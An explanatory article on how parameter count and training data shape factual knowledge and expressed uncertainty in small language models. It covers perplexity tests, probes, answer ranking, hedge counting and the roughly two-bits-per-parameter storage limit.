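# How model size and training data affect factual knowledge and expressed uncertainty in small language models

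## Background: what is meant by size, factual knowledge and expressed uncertainty

A language model is a program that takes a text, such as "Marie Curie came", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To generate sentences, software draws one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Small language models are those that can run on a laptop or a phone, or that a university group can afford to train. "Small" has no agreed boundary, but here it covers Transformers (a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies most current language models) with roughly ten million to ten billion parameters.

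Small language models mix correct facts with invented ones, and the wording often doesn't show which is which. With more parameters or more training text, a model might get more facts right or express uncertainty when it lacks the relevant fact, but neither improvement guarantees the other.

### Learning by prediction

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens for Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. Their 1.66 billion characters of text became 1.56 billion tokens. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word.

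The same group trained a Transformer of 318.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on this text. This network uses a table to replace each token with a list of 1,024 numbers, then passes the lists through 24 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the list at each position separately. In the standard layout, a layer holds about $12d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the length of the list. That makes 24 × 12 × 1,024², or about 302 million, and the token table adds another 16 million. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into one probability for every token in the vocabulary.

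A language model stores a fact across many parameters rather than in a single one. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on how models recall facts. Attention first gathers the tokens of a name into one place. The feed-forward layers then work much like a lookup table keyed on that name, and a late attention layer picks out the relevant detail, such as a person's birthplace rather than their employer.

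Training starts from random parameters. The training program takes a stretch of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. Chen and colleagues ran 15,000 such steps, each on 256 stretches of 1,024 tokens. Nobody labels statements as true or false, so a fact gets into the parameters only because it makes some later token easier to predict.

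The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For one token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and the cost climbs steeply as $p$ approaches zero. For a text of $N$ tokens the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^{L}$, which carries the same information as $L$ but is easier to interpret. Suppose "Marie Curie came" continues with the three tokens "from", "Warsaw" and a full stop, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The losses are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39. They average 1.39, and $e^{1.39}$ is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If "Lisbon" replaces "Warsaw" with a probability of 1/512 and the other two probabilities stay the same, the perplexity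 rises to 16. Researchers can use perplexity to look for facts because one wrong word can change it this much.

Perplexity is only a rough measure of factual knowledge, though. It averages over every token, so an odd turn of phrase raises it just as a false statement does. Zucchet and colleagues avoid this by measuring the loss only on the tokens that state the fact ("Warsaw", in the example). Perplexities are also hard to compare between models with different vocabularies, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step.

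### Two meanings of "more data"

A developer can train a model on more data by adding new text or by repeating the same text, and the ratio of data to model size depends on whether repeats are counted. The Classical Chinese model's corpus has 1.56 billion distinct tokens, but its 15,000 training steps processed about 3.9 billion, or two and a half passes through the corpus. Chen and colleagues put the ratio at about 5 tokens per parameter, which counts only distinct text. The ratio is about 12 if every token processed is counted.

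For any one fact, the number of exposures matters, meaning how many times the fact appears in the text during training. Both repeated passes and new text can add exposures. The phrase for "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", about a Han dynasty general, occurs 40 times in the corpus, so two and a half passes give about 100 exposures. Another pass would add 40 more in the same wordings. New text might add new wordings, but it would also bring many other facts for the model to learn with the same parameters.

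The usual guideline for training data is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind estimated in its 2022 work on a model named Chinchilla to be the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers of small models now use far more tokens per parameter. The 20-token ratio minimizes training compute, but a small model that will answer millions of queries is worth training for longer because each query takes little compute.

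The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released a typical current family of small language models on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Pretraining, the main training run, covered between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens depending on model size, and two later stages added 100 billion tokens each. Park (2026), in *Olmicro*, a Korean-language summary of the technical report, explains that Ai2 used 2,000 pretraining tokens for every parameter outside the token table, about a hundred times the Chinchilla figure. The pretraining corpus has about 6 trillion tokens, so even the largest model did not need a second pass through it.

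Others go further. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens. The last column of the table shows total training tokens divided by total parameters. The table also includes Hugging Face's SmolLM3 for comparison, with the token count that Ai2 quotes for it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
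|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese model | 318.5 million | 3.9 billion | about 12 |
| Olmicro, smallest | 275 million | 623 billion | about 2,300 |
| Olmicro, largest | 2.7 billion | 5.27 trillion | about 2,000 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 3,700 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | about 12,900 |

The first and last rows differ a thousandfold in text per parameter, so "a small model" on its own says little about how much training stands behind it. (Olmicro and LFM3 are also hybrids. They replace most of the attention layers with cheaper mechanisms, and findings about pure Transformers may not carry over to them in every detail.)

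Families like these also make it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of data. In Olmicro, each larger model was pretrained on nearly twice as much text as the one before it, so comparing the finished models changes both at once. Pythia, a widely used research family that EleutherAI released in 2023, isolates size better because its models were all trained on the same number of tokens. For Olmicro, researchers can partly solve the problem by using the 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models that Ai2 saved during training. They can compare the 2.7-billion-parameter model, at the point where it had processed 423 billion tokens, with the smallest model at the end of its pretraining. This match is still imperfect because training programs make smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of a run, which usually improves it, and the larger model would not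 have reached that stage.

Park notes that Google trained its small Gemma 3 models, and Meta its small Llama 3.2 models, partly to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Differences between model sizes in those families therefore reflect the teacher as well as the parameter count.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if the first came from a quiz sheet.

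Instruction-tuned models have had further training to make them answer requests. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example conversations. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. If the ratings come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This further training can be extensive. Before starting reinforcement learning, Liquid AI trained its 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1.75 trillion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, more than three of the five Olmicro models had in pretraining.

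The distinction between base and tuned models matters for expressed uncertainty because a developer tuning a model can write "I don't know" into the example conversations, or reward the model for saying it. In a base model, any words of doubt come from the training text. Ai2 released only the base versions of Olmicro, while Liquid AI released both kinds of LFM3. The distinction has become somewhat less clear, however, because base models may now be trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text before any tuning. For example, the last 3.5 trillion tokens of training data for LFM3's base model include records of AI agents using software tools. The Classical Chinese corpus contains no such text, which is a large part of why it is useful for studying what training on prediction alone produces.

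### Encoding, calibration and expression

Ordinary speech runs several things together in the phrase "the model knows". Three of them need separate names:

- **Encoding**: the parameters hold information about the fact, whether or not the model can produce it when asked. (Producing it is recall.) Zucchet and colleagues add that the information should not depend on one form of words. A model that can only complete the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized a string.
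- **Calibration**: the probabilities match the rate of being right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% are correct.
- **Expression**: the output contains words of doubt, or declines to answer, where the model lacks the fact.

A language model can lack factual knowledge without expressing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL, a 1.56-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2019, with "The population of Mars is approximately". The model continued with "6.6 billion people" and then gave a population density.

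There is clearly no expression here, but whether there is encoding is much less clear. The parameters may well hold the information that nobody lives on Mars, but almost the only grammatical continuation after "is approximately" is a number, so the prompt leaves little room for that information to affect the output. (The Earth had about 6.6 billion people around 2007, so the model may have attached a real figure to the wrong planet.) A better check would compare the probabilities the model gives to "Mars has no inhabitants" and "Mars has billions of inhabitants".

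The text of an answer doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. The model might have given "6.6" a probability of 90%, or it might have given it 2% and spread the rest over hundreds of other numbers. The text would be the same, because generation outputs only the sampled token and discards the probabilities. Even if the probability were known, one answer wouldn't be enough to judge calibration, which is a property of many answers taken together.

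Factual knowledge, calibration and stated uncertainty can vary independently. Zucchet and colleagues train models on biographies of invented people. As a baseline, they use a hypothetical model that has learned how common each birthplace is but not who was born where. With 200 equally common cities, this model would assign each a probability of 0.5% and be right once in 200 times. It would be perfectly calibrated without encoding a fact about any individual. It would also never generate "I don't know", because every biography in its training text names a city.

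People and models can also express uncertainty when they know the answer. Ministers in the Chinese histories often begin a detailed and confident answer with "this foolish minister does not know", only out of courtesy. A model trained to predict such texts learns the formula too. A developer could even tune a model to answer "I don't know" to every question, and its expressed uncertainty would then be useless as a guide to what it has encoded.

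How do factual knowledge and expressed uncertainty in small models change as the number of parameters or the amount of training data increases? Is the change gradual or sudden?

The second is partly a question about measurement. Suppose that during training the probability of "Warsaw" as Curie's home city rises from 0.30 to 0.34, while the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.33 to 0.31. The loss on the correct token falls from 1.20 to 1.08, a modest and smooth improvement, but a test that scores only the model's top answer would record a jump from wrong to right. A sudden change in a score can therefore come from a gradual change in the model's probabilities, so a claim that some ability "emerges" at a given size needs checking against a smoother measure before it is treated as a fact about the model.

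## How encoded facts and expressed uncertainty are measured

Researchers can't look up a fact in a model's parameters, so they infer it from the probabilities the model gives to sentences or from its activations, the lists of numbers that pass through its layers. Expressed uncertainty is easier to observe because it is in the generated text, but researchers still have to decide what counts as doubt. Several of these methods also behave differently on small models than on large ones, so an apparent effect of size can come from the method.

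### Perplexity on real and invented statements

The simplest test needs two lists of sentences, one about real events and one about invented events. The researcher computes the model's perplexity on every sentence, averages within each list and divides:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean perplexity on invented statements}}{\text{mean perplexity on real statements}}$$

A perplexity ratio above 1 means that the invented statements were less predictable to the model than the true ones. Chen and colleagues ran this test on their Classical Chinese model with three lists of 92 prompts. The first list has recorded events. The second has events that never happened, such as a Tang general's campaign against the Arab Empire. The third has semi-fabricated events, which attach an invented action to a real person and a real event. For example, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, a real event,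 and presents the art of flying. The ratio was well above 1 for both kinds of invention.

Chen and colleagues also searched the training corpus for the prompts. No complete real prompt appeared more than once, so the model had not simply memorized the sentences. But differences in how often individual phrases appear weaken the test. The date "fourth year of Zhenguan", which opens one of the real prompts, appears 1,014 times, making that prompt easier to predict regardless of what follows the date. The phrases for "campaign against the Arabs" and "Zhang Qian from India", both from invented prompts, never appear.

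A made-up pair of sentences shows how much word frequency can do alone. Suppose "Anna Berg came from London." is true and "Anna Berg came from Skopje." is false, and a model has learned nothing about Anna Berg. It has learned only that "London" follows "came from" more often than "Skopje" does, so it gives them probabilities of 1/16 and 1/1,024. Each sentence has six tokens, and the probabilities of the other five are the same in both and multiply to 1/256. Perplexity is then the sixth root of one over the probability of the whole sentence:

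$$\text{London: } (256 \times 16)^{1/6} = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{Skopje: } (256 \times 1{,}024)^{1/6} = 8$$

The perplexity ratio is 2 even though the model has not encoded where Anna Berg came from. If she had come from Skopje, the same model's ratio would have been 0.5.

The remedy is to use every place in both lists. Add Petar Ilić, who did come from Skopje, and invent a sentence that sends him to London. If the two names are equally predictable, the true sentences now have perplexities of 4 and 8, the false ones have 8 and 4, and the ratio is 1. A higher ratio would have to come from something the model has learned about which person goes with which place. (Even this isn't airtight, because a Slavic surname makes Skopje a better guess.)

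Tokenization can change the ratio too. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Skopje" into three pieces, and the last two are practically certain after the first. The false sentence now has eight tokens but the same total probability, so its perplexity drops from 8 to 4.8 and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.2. A longer sentence also lowers the ratio. In a sentence of 24 tokens, replacing London with Skopje would raise the perplexity by only 19%. Short prompts tend to have high perplexities because the model has little context for predicting their first tokens.

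These effects can be very large. The Classical Chinese model had a perplexity of 4,303.5 on the bare question "What is the internet?" and of 65 on "Someone asked: what is artificial intelligence? The answer:". Both concepts are foreign to the corpus, but the second prompt uses a stock classical formula. A single prompt like the first would raise the mean perplexity of a 92-prompt list by more than 40. Averaging the losses before taking the exponential makes the result less sensitive to such outliers.

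Invented statements are often oddly worded or implausible for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. Presenting the art of flying after an examination would be strange for anyone, so a high perplexity there may have little to do with Su Shi. A better comparison would credit him with something ordinary that he didn't do, such as writing a particular essay on salt taxes. False statements can also read smoothly and have low perplexity. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 7.9 on "Napoleon Bonaparte was the first person to send an email", while its average on the real events in the English version of the test was 10.2. The perplexity of one sentence is therefore almost no evidence of whether it is true. A difference in perplexity between a list of true statements and a list of false ones can be informative, but only if the lists match in everything except truth.

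### Loss on the tokens that state a fact

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the rest of the sentence and writing the training data themselves. Zucchet and colleagues generate biographies by drawing an invented person, choosing a sentence template for each attribute, filling in the details and shuffling the sentences. No fact in the biographies follows from another, so a model can't work out a birthplace by reasoning. They compare the loss on the attribute's tokens with that of their baseline model, which has learned only how common each answer is. If value $k$ belongs to a share $q_k$ of the population, that baseline loss is

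$$L_0 = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

which reduces to $\ln K$ when there are $K$ equally common values. For 200 equally common cities, $L_0$ is 5.30. The original version of the dataset, which Allen-Zhu and Li describe in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (2023), has 100,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possibilities, so the baseline for a birth date is 11.1.

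A loss below the baseline means the model has some information about individuals, and the size of the drop measures how much. If the loss on cities falls from 5.30 to 3.0, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 cities ($e^{3.0}$) instead of 200.

The method depends on having the right baseline. If half the population came from London and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 199 cities, $L_0$ would be 3.34. A researcher who assumed equal shares would credit a model with a great deal of knowledge when it had learned only that London is common. Attributes that depend on each other cause a similar error. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a person's employer determines the city where they work, so a model that has just read the employer's name can predict the city without having learned anything about the person. In ordinary text the true shares are unknown,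 so researchers have to estimate them from counts.

### Ranking candidate answers

For real facts, a common alternative is to give the model a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and see whether it scores the right ones higher. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this into a definition of knowledge. Take every pair made of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The model's knowledge $K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

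$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer on top}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5. A value of 1 means that every correct answer beats every wrong one.

The result depends on how the answers are scored. In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers compared two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the probability that the model would generate it ranked three pairs correctly, and "BMW" was by far the most probable answer at 0.76. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which lowers the scores of longer answers, so the researchers also tried averaging per token. That ranked only two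 pairs correctly. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability of a yes as the score, which ranked five pairs correctly.

The choice of wrong answers matters as much as the scoring method. If the set had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all the methods would have produced much the same ranking. Wrong answers picked at random are often so implausible that a model can rank them below the correct answer without having encoded the fact, so Gekhman and colleagues drew theirs from the model's own output. Ranking can also use whole statements, such as "The Empire State Building is located in New York" against "...in Paris". This suits base models, but the statements must share a fixed template, or the differences in wording discussed above will affect the ranking.

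### Linear probes

A probe looks at activations instead of output probabilities. The researcher runs a statement through the model, copies the list of numbers $h$ from one layer (often at the last token) and feeds it to a small classifier. In a linear probe, the classifier is a weighted sum that a standard function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

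Training the probe on labelled true and false statements sets its weights $w$ and constant $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth or something correlated with it.

A probe can score well by memorizing its training examples, even if the model doesn't encode whether statements are true. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list, and larger models have longer lists, so their probes have more capacity to memorize. John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. To adapt the idea to truth, a researcher could randomly label each city in the dataset heads or tails, then train an identical probe to predict the label from statements about that city. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them on new statements about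 the same cities must have memorized each city's label. If the truth probe scored 80% and the control probe scored 75%, memorization could account for most of the truth probe's accuracy. A control score of 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, would make the 80% much stronger evidence that the model encodes truth.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against memorization by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, or vice versa. They trained the probe on 2,000 questions, though 1,000 worked about as well.

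A probe may also pick up how likely an answer is instead of whether it is true. If its training pairs real answers with made-up ones, the made-up answers will usually be improbable as well as false. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used wrong answers that the model had generated itself. They also used only questions where the model's preferred answer was right, arguing that the probe might otherwise learn to recognize whether the model knows the subject at all. They did not test whether either problem would have occurred. Their training data still has some of the first problem, since each right answer was the model's top choice and each wrong one came from sampling that was deliberately made more random. However, the probe ranked answers better than their probabilities did, so it must have picked up more than likelihood.

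The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the true answer if the model had not produced it. The probe beat the best of the three probability-based scores for every model and every type of question, and its $K$ was 40% higher on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, a fourfold difference between models of nearly the same size. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 attempts.

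Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. They define knowledge as hidden only if no score computed from output probabilities can match the internal score, but they could test only three such scores. A better prompt might recover some of it. The experiment also can't show how hidden knowledge changes with model size, because sampling so many answers took so much compute that they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Finally, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it generates text.

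### Encoded but not recalled

Researchers can also observe the gap between encoding and recall without examining a model's internals. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people, then on questions about some of those people, and tested them on questions about the rest. Models that had seen each biography in five wordings, with the sentences shuffled, answered more than 96.6% of the questions correctly. Models that had seen the same facts in one fixed wording per person answered only 9.7% correctly.

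Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the gap between the facts a model encodes and those it can use, across model sizes, in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*. They first identified which of 34,000 facts a model could complete correctly. They then trained the model to pick out the document stating a given fact from a set of similar documents, and tested it only on facts it had completed correctly. The smallest model in Meta's OPT family, with 125 million parameters, could complete 34% of the facts. It found the right document for 82% of those, so it could use about 28% of all the facts. As model size increased from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the share of facts that models couldn't complete mostly shrank, while the share they could complete but not use stayed about the same.

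The most detailed measurements so far come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to every question. To test encoding, they gave the model the original passage up to the word that states the fact, then had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. For example, one passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money and stops just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks.

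A fact counts as known only if the model, without seeing the passage, answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of them ask for the bassist in different words, and the other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson helped to form. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 models when they answered without writing out any reasoning first. The last column gives the share of encoded facts that were also known.

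| Gemma 3 model | Facts encoded | Facts known | Share of encoded facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.5% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 63.8% | 23.8% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76.4% | 36.8% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its access to what it stores. They base this on facts that are encoded but not known as a share of all facts, which rises with size and levels off at about 40%. But a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, successful recall rises from 6% to 47%, so in this family the larger models were better at recall too. (Gemma 3's teacher model may also account for some of the difference.)

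Part of the gap also comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two encoding tasks 96% of the time and all four questions only 41% of the time. Real results are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but a model that recalled facts as easily as it completed passages would still show some gap.

The figures are least certain for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts for which a model gave only vague or irrelevant responses, which removed 10% of the facts for the smallest model but about 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving partial credit for vague answers raises the smallest model's encoded share from 14.3% to 21.6%. A failed completion also doesn't prove that a model hasn't encoded the fact, because a sentence can often continue correctly in several ways.

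Small models fail on rare facts for a different reason than large ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are far larger, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, including most of those from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, and mainly had trouble recalling them. The Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters encoded fewer rare facts than common ones, which explained much of their worse performance on rare facts. Writing out reasoning before answering raised the share of known facts from 23.8% to 32.1% at 12 billion parameters, but only from 1.0% to 1.9% at 1 billion.

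These results suggest another interpretation of hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues propose that a model could state some of the facts that seem accessible only through a probe if the prompt resembled the training text where those facts first appeared. The two studies used different facts and mostly different models, so neither shows how much of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured would disappear with such prompts.

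### Counting and rating words of doubt

Measures of expressed uncertainty use generated text, and the simplest one counts hedges. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searched them for a list of Classical Chinese expressions, including "do not know", "have never heard", "how could one know" and "some say". For English models, their list included "not sure", "perhaps" and "unknown".

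They call the method crude, and it can both count sentences that express no doubt and miss sentences that do. "The general did not know that the bridge had fallen" contains a listed phrase but expresses no doubt on the writer's part. "Sources differ on this" expresses doubt but may contain nothing on the list. The counts can also rest on very few prompts. The English test had ten questions that the models might be expected to answer, with 30 samples each. A hedging rate of 4% would be 12 of those 300 samples, and all 12 could come from a single question whose answers tend to include the word "perhaps".

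Rating a whole sentence captures more than counting words does. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four large models write answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal. They sampled 10,000 of the sentences, and five online workers rated the confidence each one conveyed from 0 to 100. They used these ratings to train a small language model, called a mapper, to score the confidence of a sentence.

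On sentences held back for testing, the mapper's mean squared error was 51, so it typically missed the average human rating by about 7 points. GPT-5, when asked directly for a rating, had a mean squared error of 183, or a typical miss of about 14 points. An earlier study's method, which has a model judge how decisive a sentence is, typically missed by about 17 points when used with GPT-5.

The mapper's precision comes partly from how the researchers cleaned the data. They kept only ratings close to the average for the intended confidence level, which removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Only 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the test set, and 64 of those were from the high-confidence level. Some discarded ratings were careless, but others must have been honest disagreement. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could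 reasonably convey 30% or 70% confidence.

They then used the mapper to test whether models hedge more on wrong answers than on right ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, is the only clearly small model in the study. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it scored 0.48 when asked plainly and 0.66 when the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain. On the easier NQ-Open, it scored 0.50 and 0.57.

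Most of the larger models also improved when told to hedge, some of them much more. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.62 to 0.82 on SimpleQA. GPT-5 improved only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53, while the smaller GPT-5 nano scored 0.69 even before being told to hedge, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hedge without a special prompt. For each of 200 training questions, they sampled ten answers from the model and measured how much the answers agreed in meaning. They then trained the model on sentences whose confidence matched the level of agreement. With a plain prompt, the tuned model scored 0.58 on SimpleQA and 0.73 on NQ-Open. The original model therefore had usable information about its own uncertainty, at least on the easier questions, but its wording did not reflect that information under a plain prompt.

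### Scoring abstention

The three studies above score refusals to answer differently. Tao and colleagues count a refusal as an answer with zero confidence when they compare right and wrong answers, but exclude it when they measure calibration. Calderon and colleagues ignore refusals, so a model that answers a question correctly once and declines seven times gets a perfect score on that question. Gekhman and colleagues allow two of their models to output "None", which their grading rules would mark as wrong.

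The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another answers 50, gets 35 right and declines the rest. The first gives more correct answers, but the second is more accurate when it answers (70% against 40%) and gives fewer wrong answers (15 against 60). Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately avoids having to rank the models by a single score.

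Even those three counts don't show whether the model declined the right questions, so a researcher can ask the declined questions again with a prompt that demands an answer. If the second model then got 30 of its 50 right, it had declined many questions it could answer, whereas getting only 2 right would mean its abstentions were well placed.

### Why questions work badly on base models

All the external measures depend on the output being an answer, but a base model's continuation may not be one. When Chen and colleagues gave their Classical Chinese model the question "Can water burn?", it produced a complaint about how gentlemen of the day seek profit from others. The prompt "Someone asked: can a cat be emperor? The answer:" produced a "yes", followed by a question about whether one may sacrifice a cat and an answer to that question. The water passage expresses neither doubt nor a claim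 about whether water can burn, so counting it as a confident error would be a mistake.

Prompts with a false premise, like the one about the population of Mars, reveal little about the facts a model has encoded. The most natural continuation of "Napoleon Bonaparte was the first person to send an email" is more of the same story, because a correction seldom follows such an opening.

The usual workaround is to put several solved questions before the real one, so that the model is likely to continue with an answer. But the examples also affect how often the model hedges. If none of them ends in "I don't know", the model is unlikely to produce the phrase, and if half of them do, it may produce it half the time whatever the question. A fairer test keeps the examples fixed and compares how probable "I don't know" is after questions the model can answer and after questions it can't. If the phrase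 is consistently more probable after questions the model can't answer, the model has begun to connect it with missing facts, even if the phrase is still too improbable to appear in sampled text.

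## Parameter count and the number of facts a model can store

A model's parameters can hold only a finite amount of information, so a model of a given size can store only a limited number of facts. Researchers measure this limit in bits so that they can add up the information in different kinds of facts, such as a birth date and a birthplace. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

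### Counting facts in bits

A fact that could equally well have taken any of $K$ values carries $\log_2 K$ bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people, a birth date has 67,200 possible values:

$$\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16.0 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing the baseline loss of 11.1 from the previous section by $\ln 2$ converts it to about 16 bits. A birth city (one of 200) adds 7.6 bits, a university (one of 300) 8.2, a field of study (one of 100) 6.6, an employer (one of 263) 8.0 and a pronoun 1. The total is about 47.6 bits per person. The city where they work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

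Partly learned facts still add to the number of bits stored. If the loss on birth cities falls from the baseline of 5.30 to 3.0, the model has stored (5.30 − 3.0)/0.693, or about 3.3 of the 7.6 bits, even if its top answer is usually wrong.

The 2024 installment of *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, divides the total by the number of parameters to get a capacity ratio:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

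Here $N$ is the number of people and $P$ the number of parameters. $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of attributes, while $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the losses on a person's name and attributes. The first term is there because the model also has to learn which names exist, which takes about 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a model can reach such losses on randomly generated data only if its parameters contain at least this many bits, up to small correction terms. The proof requires random data because a programmer could write the answers for a fixed set of facts into the software, and the model would then need no parameters.

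### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained Transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. They again built the biographies from shuffled sentence templates, this time with six sentences per biography and 50 templates per sentence. In the main experiment, each person's biography appeared 1,000 times, almost always in new wording.

At every scale, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Whenever the data required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the model learned nearly all of it. The number and width of the layers made little difference in models with at least two layers.

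At 2 bits per parameter, the 318.5-million-parameter version of the Classical Chinese model would have a capacity of 637 million bits. If it stored nothing else, that would be enough for about 40 million birth dates or about 12 million complete biographies with names.

With only 100 exposures per person, the best ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter, which halves these figures. In real training, facts often get fewer exposures than that. The Classical Chinese model made two and a half passes over its corpus, so a fact would need to occur 400 times in the corpus to get 1,000 exposures, while a minor official mentioned twice in the histories gets five.

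Allen-Zhu and Li got ratios of about 2 with several kinds of text: a single fixed biography per person, biographies that Meta's Llama 2 had rewritten in 40 versions, and made-up identification codes of many lengths. Varying the wording slightly increased the number of facts stored, apparently because a model that sees one fixed text uses some of its parameters to memorize the phrasing. Models trained on varied wording and then fine-tuned on questions could also recall most of the stored facts, as in Part 3.2, though models right at the capacity limit lost about a sixth of their accuracy.

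Allen-Zhu and Li also predict that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They believe, but did not measure, that the 20.5 billion words in these sources contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and the prediction depends on this estimate. It also assumes that the model is exposed to every fact 1,000 times during training.

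### Architecture, compression and junk data

The table converts the main results into approximate bits per parameter. Where Allen-Zhu and Li give only the factor by which capacity falls, the figure is the original ratio divided by that factor.

| Training condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 |
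| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, Llama or Mistral design | 0.8 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk data | 0.05 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk data, useful text marked | 0.5 |

At 1,000 exposures, even models without feed-forward layers stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too, although feed-forward layers may usually work like a lookup table. The design mattered more at 100 exposures, when removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a third. The Llama and Mistral designs also stored less, because they use a type of feed-forward layer that takes longer to train.

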